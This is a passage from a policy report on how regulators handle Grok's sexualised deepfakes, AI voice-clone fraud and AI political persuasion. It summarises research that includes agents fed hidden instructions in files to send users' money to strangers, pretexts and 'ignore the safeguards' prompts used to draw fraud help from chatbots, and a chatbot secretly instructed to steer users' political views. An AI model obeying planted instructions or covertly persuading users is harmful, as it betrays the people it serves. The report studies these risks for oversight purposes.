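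This lets privacy regulators examine many more stages than online safety regulators can. For example, a woman might post a holiday photograph on X, and the developer may use it to train a model. Later a stranger gives the photograph to Grok, which generates a fake nude of her, and the stranger posts it. A privacy regulator can ask whether the companies had a lawful reason for using her data at each of these stages, whereas Ofcom's duties on illegal content apply only once someone posts the fake.

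In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. ICO (2026) said it would examine "the development and deployment of the Grok services", including the companies' technical design choices and safeguards. The ICO can demand information, order changes and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

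An Irish case from 2024 shows that regulators can use this control over development in practice. The Data Protection Commission, Ireland's privacy regulator, used an urgent High Court procedure for the first time to challenge X's use of European users' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop, and the case ended when it made that undertaking permanent, according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*. The commission later opened another inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok, so the undertaking had not settled every question about the training data.

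*X marks the spot*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, called the ICO's investigation "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path" because its legal questions were familiar. That was probably right about the law, but the case has not publicly moved faster than Ofcom's.

### An invented person and a private user

If a user asks Grok for a nude woman without naming anyone or supplying a photograph, and the model invents a face, privacy law does not apply to the picture because it is not about an identifiable person. A regulator could still examine whether the developer lawfully used photographs of real people to train the model, but that would be a separate complaint.

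Privacy law applies if the user adds a real woman's name, or if the invented face is close enough to hers that people recognise it. A sexual image of an invented child is illegal in Britain anyway, but the police and Ofcom would have to deal with it. Privacy law is therefore well suited to intimate images of real people, who are recognisable almost by definition, but it does not cover some CSAM.

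In the other example, a man at home uses standalone Grok to undress a colleague in a photograph and shows nobody the result. British and European privacy law exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, so a privacy regulator would struggle to act against him. But the exemption does not cover the company whose commercial service processes the photograph.

X and xAI made a similar argument in Canada. They said they did not need the consent of the people shown because users decided what to generate and did so for "personal" and "artistic" purposes. The commissioner disagreed because, although users supplied the prompts, the companies had built and hosted the tool, collected the data and made money from the service.

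The commissioner accepted that a general-purpose platform might find it difficult, or even impossible, to verify the consent of everyone in a photograph. That did not excuse the companies, because they had created the difficulty by choosing to offer the tool. If they could not check consent, they needed safeguards that would reliably prevent sexualised deepfakes.

If the man downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on his own computer, no company would receive the photograph. A privacy regulator could examine only how the developer had trained the model. The police would deal with the man, since creating the image is now a crime.

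### What the privacy cases produced

| Authority | Case announced or opened | Maximum fine | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's privacy commissioner | 15 January | None | Breach found on 11 June, not resolved |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | 3 February | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | Apparently no decision |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | 17 February | €20 million or 4% of turnover | Apparently no decision |

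Canada's commissioner found two breaches. X and xAI had not obtained valid consent, and a reasonable person would not consider it appropriate to offer a tool that could make sexualised deepfakes in these circumstances. xAI had considered the risk of sexual exploitation before the episode, but rated the occasional generation of such deepfakes as a "low" risk because of its existing safeguards. It had not considered what would happen if large numbers of people tried at once. It had also decided that the @Grok account did not need its own assessment, because the account was only another way to use existing features. The commissioner considered this a mistake, because @Grok showed its output to everyone in a thread.

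The companies' later evidence did not persuade the commissioner either. X reported that its changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. Without the original number, nobody could tell how many remained. The commissioner also thought that ten days was too long to wait for technical restrictions when people might be generating millions of images.

It recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that the safeguards worked. They refused, and the commissioner could not make them comply. But they agreed to annual audits by an independent third party, quarterly reports with statistics, and regular checks for deepfakes that got past the safeguards. If they keep these promises, the audits could provide the kind of evidence missing from the public record, including for standalone Grok.

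In a statement on the findings, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked for the power to fine companies and order them to comply. The case supports that request fairly well. The commissioner established the facts faster than the other two regulators, but when the companies disagreed with its main recommendation, it had to rely on their promises.

The Irish inquiry covers similar questions about people in the European Union and the wider European Economic Area. The Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining the creation and publication of intimate and sexualised images on X, including images of children. GRC Report's *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm* explains that the issues include whether X built data protection into the design and assessed the impact beforehand. Canada's conclusions do not bind the Irish or British regulators, but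 those regulators may find Canada's account of the companies' risk assessments useful.

Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that ten developers outside the Grok case changed their data practices under the ICO's supervision. This suggests that a regulator with legal powers can sometimes get changes without a formal penalty, although it does not show what the ICO will conclude about Grok.

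### The European Commission and the United States

The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January. Like Ofcom, it is investigating X as a platform, focusing on whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features. Its concerns include content that may amount to CSAM, according to Digital Watch's *Ireland’s DPC opens data privacy probe into X’s Grok*. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of worldwide turnover.

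Outside researchers could help in cases like this, but X has not always let them. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research on non-consensual sexual images, a problem on the platform that went beyond Grok. Researchers could estimate Grok's output because the images were public and could be collected in bulk. A company that restricts such collection makes it harder for anyone to check whether its safeguards have improved.

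Other countries acted more directly. French authorities raided X's Paris offices in a criminal investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes*. A ban takes effect much sooner than a finding about risk management, but it also blocks harmless uses of the chatbot.

Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that Grok kept operating in the United States with limited government intervention. The main federal law on nonconsensual intimate images is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing such images of identifiable people, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request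 from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

That duty began more than four months after the peak of the Grok episode. It would have helped some victims, but only after they had found and reported the pictures. At CCDH's estimated rate of about 190 a minute, Grok would have posted over half a million more sexualised images in the 48 hours X had to remove the first one. The Act also covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so it would not apply to most pictures of people in bikinis. The removal duty does not require xAI to stop its model from making the images.

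California's Department of Justice opened an investigation of xAI in January, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to the company demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. Unlike a removal request, this demand concerned Grok itself.

### Whether AISI had tested Grok

On 29 January a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had assessed Grok for harms before its launch. Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, replied for the government that AISI regularly tests models from leading laboratories, but that ministers "do not provide a running commentary on which models we test", for commercial and security reasons. Another question was about what information the department held on AISI's assessment of Grok. In an answer of 5 March, also titled *Grok*, Narayan (2026) again declined to identify the models AISI was testing, and said the government would not disclose which ones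 it had access to.

There are decent reasons for this. Developers may stop showing AISI unannounced models if ministers disclose the developers' plans. News that a model had failed a test could also attract people who want to misuse it. Even a positive answer could mislead the public, since a company might advertise the test as proof of safety.

These reasons are stronger for test results and unreleased models than for Grok. By January the chatbot had been on sale for more than two years, and anyone who opened X could see its weakness. An abuser would have learned almost nothing from confirmation that AISI had tested it. AISI does name some of the models it tests, as it did in July when it and CAISI published their review of Kimi K3. This weakens a case the government could argue, that ministers must always refuse to confirm testing because people would otherwise draw conclusions from each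 silence.

The secrecy makes it hard to learn from what happened. There are at least four possibilities, and they call for different remedies:

- **AISI had no access to Grok before launch.** A legal right to test models would help.
- **AISI had access but did not test for sexual images.** Ministers could give it clearer instructions.
- **AISI found the weakness and xAI did not fix it.** Someone would need the power to order a repair.
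- **AISI tested for the weakness and missed it.** The tests need to improve.

The access powers the government sought in October 2026 would solve the problem only if AISI had lacked access. Parliament cannot judge whether these powers are the right response without knowing what went wrong. Ministers could have explained this to a parliamentary committee in confidence or, without naming a company, stated whether AISI's tests of image models normally include requests to undress someone.

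Even a test before launch might not have been enough. AISI could have found in July 2025 that Grok's new image model complied with requests to put a real person in a bikini. To predict what happened in December, it would also have needed to know that xAI would add an editing button to other people's photographs and that the @Grok account would post the results publicly.

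## Fraud and impersonation

Suppose again that a man sends £3,000 to a stranger after hearing a computer-generated copy of his daughter's voice say she needs hospital treatment. In Britain the banks would probably have to refund most of it. In the United States or Singapore he would probably bear the loss. The use of AI makes hardly any difference, because the refund rules depend on who made the payment and where it went.

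AI safety institutes have studied fraud too. Nine members of the Network published a joint test in 2025, and AISI published its own study in 2026. Both covered text-based AI systems, so neither shows how much a cloned voice helps a fraudster.

### How much fraud uses AI

Official loss figures generally do not separate fraud that used AI from other fraud. In June 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, announced that people had reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, and about $16 billion to fraud of all kinds. They reported losing nearly $1 billion to criminals posing as businesses and about $920 million to those posing as government agencies. The announcement does not mention AI, so its figures cannot be used to estimate how much of the increase is due to cloned voices.

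British figures also do not isolate the losses caused by AI. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) cites losses of £106 million a year from romance fraud and an average of more than £10,000 when someone impersonates a chief executive, but neither figure is specific to AI. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Scams Cause Surge in UK Financial Fraud Losses* (2026), a summary written by AI, links the technology to losses of over £576 million in 2025. It does not show how many of those scams involved AI, so the figure is probably a total for certain kinds of scam, whether or not they involved AI.

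Victims' reports are not enough to establish whether a scam call used an AI-generated voice. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listened to 16 clips from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance at telling generated voices from human ones. They often thought the human recordings were artificial, so a victim who reports a cloned voice may have spoken to a human mimic.

### Who could stop the call

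The company that supplies the voice software has the first chance to prevent fraud. ElevenLabs, a large voice AI company, says it requires verification before anyone clones a voice, blocks copies of politicians and celebrities, and offers a tool that recognises audio made with its own software. Only the verification would protect someone who is not well known, such as a fraud victim's daughter. In Britain, supplying something for use in fraud is a crime if the supplier knows it is designed for fraud or intends someone to use it that way. An honest company with weak checks does not commit this crime, and an AI safety institute could only advise it to improve them.

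Phone companies in Britain and the United States must block some calls that display false numbers. This does not stop a criminal who calls from an ordinary prepaid phone, because the number displayed is genuine and the companies do not listen to conversations. A platform that carries a criminal's advertisement showing a cloned face could have duties under online safety law, but Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover a live phone call between two people.

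The father's bank has the last good chance to stop the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. But a £3,000 payment to a new payee may not be enough to meet that test.

Police in Singapore have also been able to intervene at this stage since July 2025. They can order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer, even if that person insists the payment is genuine. This drastic power is meant for people whom nobody can persuade, but it would suit the case of a father convinced he had just spoken to his daughter.

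Elsewhere, the police mostly get involved after victims have lost their money. English law defines fraud by false representation as a dishonest statement that the speaker knows is or might be untrue, made to gain something or cause a loss. This definition covers false statements made with a cloned voice as well as those made in a forged letter.

### Who bears the loss

| How the money left the account | Britain | Singapore | United States |
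|---|---|---|---|
| The victim sent it to an account in the same country | The two banks, half each | The victim | Usually the victim |
| The victim sent it abroad | Usually the victim | The victim | Usually the victim |
| A criminal took it after the victim typed a password into a fake bank website | Usually the bank | The bank or phone company if it failed in certain duties, otherwise the victim | Usually the bank |

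Since October 2024, when a customer in Britain is tricked into sending money to a fraudster, the sending bank must normally refund the customer within five business days. It recovers half from the receiving bank. The sending bank may deduct up to £100, and the scheme began with a limit of £85,000 per claim. Splitting the cost gives the receiving bank a reason to look harder at customers who open accounts to collect stolen money.

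A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The use of a cloned voice might matter only here, because few people would call a father grossly negligent for believing what sounded like his own child, especially when listeners do so badly in tests at telling cloned voices from real ones.

The exclusion of foreign payments matters more. The daughter is supposedly in a hospital abroad, so the criminal could plausibly ask the father to pay into a foreign account, which the British scheme would not cover. Among businesses, the scheme covers only the smallest. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video meeting with fake versions of senior colleagues. A company of that size could not have used the scheme even for a payment within Britain.

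Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework began two months after the British scheme and works differently. It covers phishing, in which a criminal poses as a legitimate organisation and gets the victim to enter account details on a fake website. If the bank failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending an alert about the payment, it pays. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block scam texts as required, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. The framework excludes payments that victims make themselves, so it would not help the father.

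### The American impersonation rule

The FTC's Impersonation Rule, which took effect in April 2024, bans impersonating businesses and government agencies and lets the FTC sue for civil penalties and money to repay victims. The FTC has brought a dozen cases under the rule and obtained over $70 million for consumers, about 2% of what people reported losing to impostors in 2025 alone. The cases the FTC lists concern matters such as fake tax services, health insurance and debt relief, and it does not describe any as involving a cloned voice.

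The FTC's rule does not cover someone who pretends to be a private individual. If one caller imitates a person's daughter and a second claims to work for a hospital, the second caller might break the rule, but the first would not. Imitating the daughter to get money is still illegal under the FTC's general ban on deception, though the agency has stronger remedies under the rule.

In 2024 the FTC proposed extending its impersonation rule to cover impersonation of individuals, and cited AI deepfakes as a reason. It also considered penalising companies that supply tools they know, or have reason to know, impostors will use. That provision could have applied to a voice-cloning company that ignored obvious abuse.

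Technology groups objected strongly to the second idea. The Federal Register's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) records that they questioned whether companies would have to police how customers used their products, and whether this would discourage useful inventions. The FTC dropped the idea in December 2024, before the change of administration. The objection has some merit for a general audio editor, but much less for a service that will copy any voice a stranger uploads.

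The proposal to extend the Impersonation Rule to individuals had wider support. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and a software industry association backed it while opposing liability for toolmakers. The FTC planned a hearing on the proposal for 17 January 2025, but the extension does not seem to have become law since. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* for 2026 still lists the Impersonation Rule among current rulemakings, but most entries are routine reviews. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026), the FTC promises to enforce existing laws and does not mention the extension.

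A new rule aimed at AI tools looks even less likely. National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau as saying there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules. A month earlier, the agency had set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool it had accused of helping users write false product reviews.

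### AI voices in robocalls

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, ruled unanimously in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A caller who uses one therefore generally needs the recipient's consent first. A draft order that the FCC circulated in 2026 repeats the consent requirement and counts any call with an artificial voice as a robocall, so even a single call to one person would qualify.

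The ruling's consent requirement will not deter criminals who are already committing fraud. It is more useful against businesses and campaigners who might otherwise have claimed that generated voices were legal. The FCC later proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and new rules for them (FCC, 2024), but there is no clear sign that it adopted either.

The best-known case involved an election. Shortly before the ruling, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged robocalls to thousands of New Hampshire homes in an imitation of President Biden's voice. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined him $6 million under a law against falsifying caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million for breaking caller ID rules, according to The Record's *Telecom company hit with $1 million penalty over AI-generated fake Biden robocalls*. Both penalties could have been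 imposed even if a human mimic had recorded the message.

A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all state criminal charges in June 2025, although he admitted creating the calls (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025).

### The joint test on fraud by AI agents

In the Network's third joint test, published in July 2025, Singapore led the part that tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and Britain led a separate part on cyberattacks. The full report is *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

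The members gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. About half the tasks concerned fraud. One agent ran on a large closed model and the other on a smaller open-weight model. Both had simulated tools, so they could appear to read a file or move money without affecting anyone.

Some fraud tasks were openly criminal, such as creating a false identity and using it to apply for a US Social Security number. An agent passed these only if it refused outright. In other tasks, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed these if it neither refused the user's request nor carried out the hidden instruction.

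The agents passed about 35% of the fraud tasks and about the same share of the sensitive-information tasks. Across both subjects, the closed model averaged 46% and the open-weight model 23%. Results were slightly better in English overall, but not for both models.

An agent could fail a test by starting a fraud without finishing it, or by refusing a harmless request because of a hidden instruction, so a pass rate of 35% does not mean that the agents carried out the other 65% of the frauds. The agents also often used their tools incorrectly, which made it hard to tell how they would behave if they were more capable.

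Seah and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. They ran each combination of model and language only once, and a difference of two percentage points could amount to just three tasks. Translation errors broke some of the tools, and in a few cases an agent detected that it was in a simulation. The members deliberately built simple agents with few protections to expose basic safety problems. Their main aim was to learn how to run such tests, not to measure what the models could do.

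The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI models used to grade the test results disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks. In one case the graders classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

Kenya supplied ten of the fraud tasks, on subjects including phishing and impersonation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record that Kenya ran the models itself, so it may have been able to contribute to the test but not repeat it. The exercise did not involve copying anyone's voice or face.

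Singapore and Korea later ran a follow-up that covered data leakage rather than fraud. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes their tests of whether agents would accidentally disclose information during 12 routine office and web tasks.

### AISI's study of chatbots and fraud

Mai and colleagues, all at AISI, studied whether chatbots would help a criminal run a romance scam, impersonate a chief executive or steal someone's identity. They wrote conversations of 12 prompts, with two prompts for each stage of a fraud, from choosing a victim to avoiding detection and reaching more people. Each conversation had an openly criminal version and one that gave an innocent excuse, such as preparing a presentation on security.

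Researchers ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models and had another model grade each answer from 1 to 6. For practical usefulness, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only general information, and 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning a criminal could use the material immediately. Giving an innocent reason for a request raised the average score by 0.86 points, while adding simple instructions to ignore the safeguards made no measurable difference.

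Two of the models were "uncensored", meaning retrained to remove their safeguards. They gave ready-to-use material 22.5% of the time. One of them supplied false backstories for dating profiles.

In its summary of its study *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the most harmful answers as "almost entirely concentrated" in open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The paper's figures suggest a wider spread. The uncensored models accounted for only about one run in 15 and probably produced about a quarter of the ready-to-use material. AISI may also be counting other open-weight models whose safeguards were weak to begin with.

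Mai and colleagues' results are reassuring about 2025 chatbots when used by criminals who make little effort. The study did not test expert methods of bypassing safeguards, and it relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would have found. Mai and colleagues also note that much of the reported AI fraud uses generated images and video, which they did not test.

### What a regulator could do with the results

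A regulator could not open a case based on the joint test, because the members did not name the models. Even with the names, a single run on simulated tools would be weak evidence against a company. But a regulator that already had the power to demand information from a company selling a payment agent could use the test to decide what to ask, such as how often the agent obeys instructions hidden in a document and whether people had checked the grading.

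AISI's study names the models it tested, and its prompts are available to verified researchers, so a regulator's experts might be able to repeat it on newer models. But a bad score would not be an offence, because Britain has no general rule that a chatbot must refuse to help with fraud. Ministers are consulting on an extension of online safety law that might create one.

Neither set of results would help a bank decide whether to refund the father, because the bank would need to know where he sent the money and what warnings he saw. There is also no chatbot conversation to examine, since the exchange was a phone call.

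### Why agreement has produced little shared work

Institutes and regulators agree more clearly on fraud than on any other risk from generated content. Fraud is a crime in every member country, its losses can be measured in money, and hardly anyone defends it as free speech. British ministers included it in AISI's new remit, and UKAuthority reported that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, urged AISI to make fraud an immediate priority for testing. The FTC has pursued impostors under both Biden and Trump.

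In Britain, police and policy officials checked AISI's fraud scenarios and helped write the grading scale. The partners that Mai and colleagues describe do not include banks or financial regulators, even though these institutions know the most about the payments.

One reason is that each side can do its job without the other. A bank can apply the refund rules without knowing what software the criminal used, and AISI can count how often models refuse requests without payment data. There is also less to share in the United States, because fraud is no longer one of CAISI's tasks and the FTC has stepped back from rules on AI tools.

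The Network's research agenda on generated content had no separate topic on fraud. The joint test it published alongside the agenda did not include generated voices or faces.

AISI could now fill part of that gap. Under a three-year agreement, ElevenLabs is giving it access to advanced voice models for large-scale experiments on whether people can tell they are talking to an AI agent, and whether knowing this changes what they are willing to disclose. If people remain just as trusting after they learn a voice is artificial, banks would have good reason to delay more payments rather than rely on warnings about cloned voices.

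## Political persuasion and false information

Fraud is a crime in every country in the Network, but most attempts to change people's political views are legal, and so are many false statements. It is usually legal for a chatbot to talk a voter out of supporting a tax rise, even if some of its figures are wrong. A public body that wanted to prevent this would have to decide which political arguments people should hear.

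Political persuasion is the hardest risk to assign to anyone. AISI studies how persuasive AI models are, which is one part of the risk that a government institute can study without taking sides. The US government has given NIST two instructions on the subject that may conflict. Courts and election authorities can act on some fakes, mostly those about a particular candidate or from a foreign state.

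### The argument for keeping the state out

The case against giving this work to a government institute rests on four claims:

1. Most political content that misleads people is lawful.
2. An institute that objected to lawful content would need some standard other than the law, such as whether a statement is false or misleading.
3. In politics people disagree about what is false or misleading, and the ministers who fund the institute have an interest in the answer.
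4. Companies would act on the institute's opinion even if it were only advice, because they want to stay on good terms with the government.

If all four are true, an institute that set out to reduce political misinformation could end up policing opinion.

Some false political content can be identified without political judgement, such as a message that gives the wrong polling date or a video of a speech the candidate never made. Singapore's election law relies on this, since its test is only whether the candidate really said or did what the material shows. But these cases are a small part of political persuasion. A chatbot can also mislead someone with accurate facts that all favour one side, and checking whether each fact is true would not reveal the problem.

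Two states and several social media users argued before the US Supreme Court that federal officials had pushed platforms into removing lawful posts. In 2024 the court rejected their case because they had not shown that they were entitled to sue, so it did not decide whether the pressure was unlawful.

Even if all four claims are true, an institute can measure how far a model moves people's opinions without deciding which opinions are right. Researchers can have the model argue for a policy with some people and against it with others. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes two studies that randomised the direction in this way so that the experiments would not shift opinion overall. AISI can do such work even though ministers have told it not to focus on freedom of speech.

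### AISI's contest between AI and human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), AISI's main study of this kind, compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Five of the study's eight researchers work at the institute.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI model or a person who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points further each group of human persuaders moved opinion than the control conversation did, and how much further the AI models moved it than each of those groups.

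| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes only from the experiment they took part in, so that row adds up to a slightly different AI score than the other rows.

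The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, 43 of them could then practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

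AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A legal limit on speed and length would therefore make chatbots less persuasive without anyone having to judge the content of their messages, but it would also make them less useful to anyone who wants a long answer to an ordinary question.

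The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing errors, and their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong.

The reply about measurement does not cover these last results. Researchers can count claims without judging them, but to count accurate claims they have to decide which ones are accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues did so, and found some models more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. That is reasonable in a research paper, but if AISI regularly ranked companies by the accuracy of their chatbots' political answers, it would be much closer to the referee that critics fear.

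The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

Most of the effect on opinion had worn off when the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also gone after about four and a half months.

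American research has found similar short-term effects. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in these studies had agreed to a conversation, and the researchers chose its subject, whereas people who use a chatbot to plan a holiday have not agreed to discuss politics. A company that wanted to influence them would have to wait until politics came up, or raise it and risk their noticing the attempt.

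Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with a chatbot they had built. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
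- A second group used the ordinary chatbot.
- A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The covert effect could easily be zero, since its margin of error runs from -1.6 to 3.7 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was detectable, but only about a tenth the size of the open one.

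The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity does not fully explain the result. Users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their views shifted no more. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

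The covert group was slightly more likely than other participants to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study. They used it about as much as the others during the eight weeks, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

The difference in lasting influence is probably smaller than the gap between 1 and 21 points, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. In AISI's study, about a seventh of AI's effect remained months later. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 3 would remain. This estimate is rough because the two studies covered different policies in different countries.

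A determined company might also build a more persuasive chatbot than this one. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and deliberately kept them restrained, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive or give it biased sources. However, the researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. They add that even a small shift could matter in a close election.

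The two studies are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how strongly a conversation persuades people, and they acknowledge that its real influence depends on how often people have such conversations. AISI can measure persuasive strength if it has access to a model, but it would need the companies' records of what people ask to find out how often these conversations happen. Anthropic has published some figures, which Velez and colleagues cite. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

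Velez and colleagues also suggest independent audits, in which outsiders regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. An institute could do this well because it would need to detect changes in the answers without judging which answer was correct. Its staff would still need a definition of "political" that both government and opposition could accept.

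### What the AI Action Plan tells NIST to do

The slides that NIST showed its advisers list the plan's two instructions about model output side by side. NIST should revise its AI Risk Management Framework "to eliminate references to misinformation", along with references to climate change and to diversity, equity and inclusion. It should also study Chinese models for "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results "as appropriate".

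NIST had not finished revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) by August 2026, when the online copy still carried a notice that a revised version was in progress.

After the change, companies can still check whether their chatbots invent news, but a safety team will find it harder to argue for money for such checks if the government's own guide no longer mentions the problem. The plan's instruction names only the main framework, not NIST's separate guide to generative AI, published in July 2024, which lists "information integrity" among 12 risks.

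### CAISI's tests for party talking points

CAISI carried out the second task within about two months, testing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones. According to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*, the political part of the test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics. CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so its results don't reflect any filter that DeepSeek adds to its online service.

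The main finding of NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives the underlying percentages: DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Americans who asked questions in English would therefore seldom have seen these talking points.

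CAISI repeated the test that November on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. This time CAISI published a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of party talking points that a model agrees with in an answer. The model scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because CAISI had expanded its set of questions.

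CAISI calls the result a measure of censorship, but a model can censor a subject without repeating any talking points, by declining to discuss it. A model that refused every question might therefore appear almost free of propaganda on CAISI's score. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a separate study of nine models and 145 sensitive questions, in which Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time and Western ones at most 3%.

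CAISI's later reviews of Chinese models don't include the political test. CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro on subjects such as hacking, programming and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and the joint review of Kimi K3 that NIST published also omit the test. CAISI may have run it without publishing the results, which the words "as appropriate" would allow.

### Whether the two instructions are consistent

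The two instructions conflict if they are meant to keep the government from judging what is true. One removes misinformation from a list of risks, but the other led CAISI to label statements about Chinese history and politics "inaccurate and misleading".

CAISI only publishes results and the risk framework is voluntary, so neither restricts anybody. CAISI's lack of restrictions therefore does not explain why the government should drop one and keep the other.

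A better answer is that the American constitution protects the speech of citizens, not that of the Chinese Communist Party. Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 1965 when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist mail from abroad. But publishing a test doesn't restrict that right, and the results may help people decide which model to use. The two instructions are compatible if they are about foreign influence.

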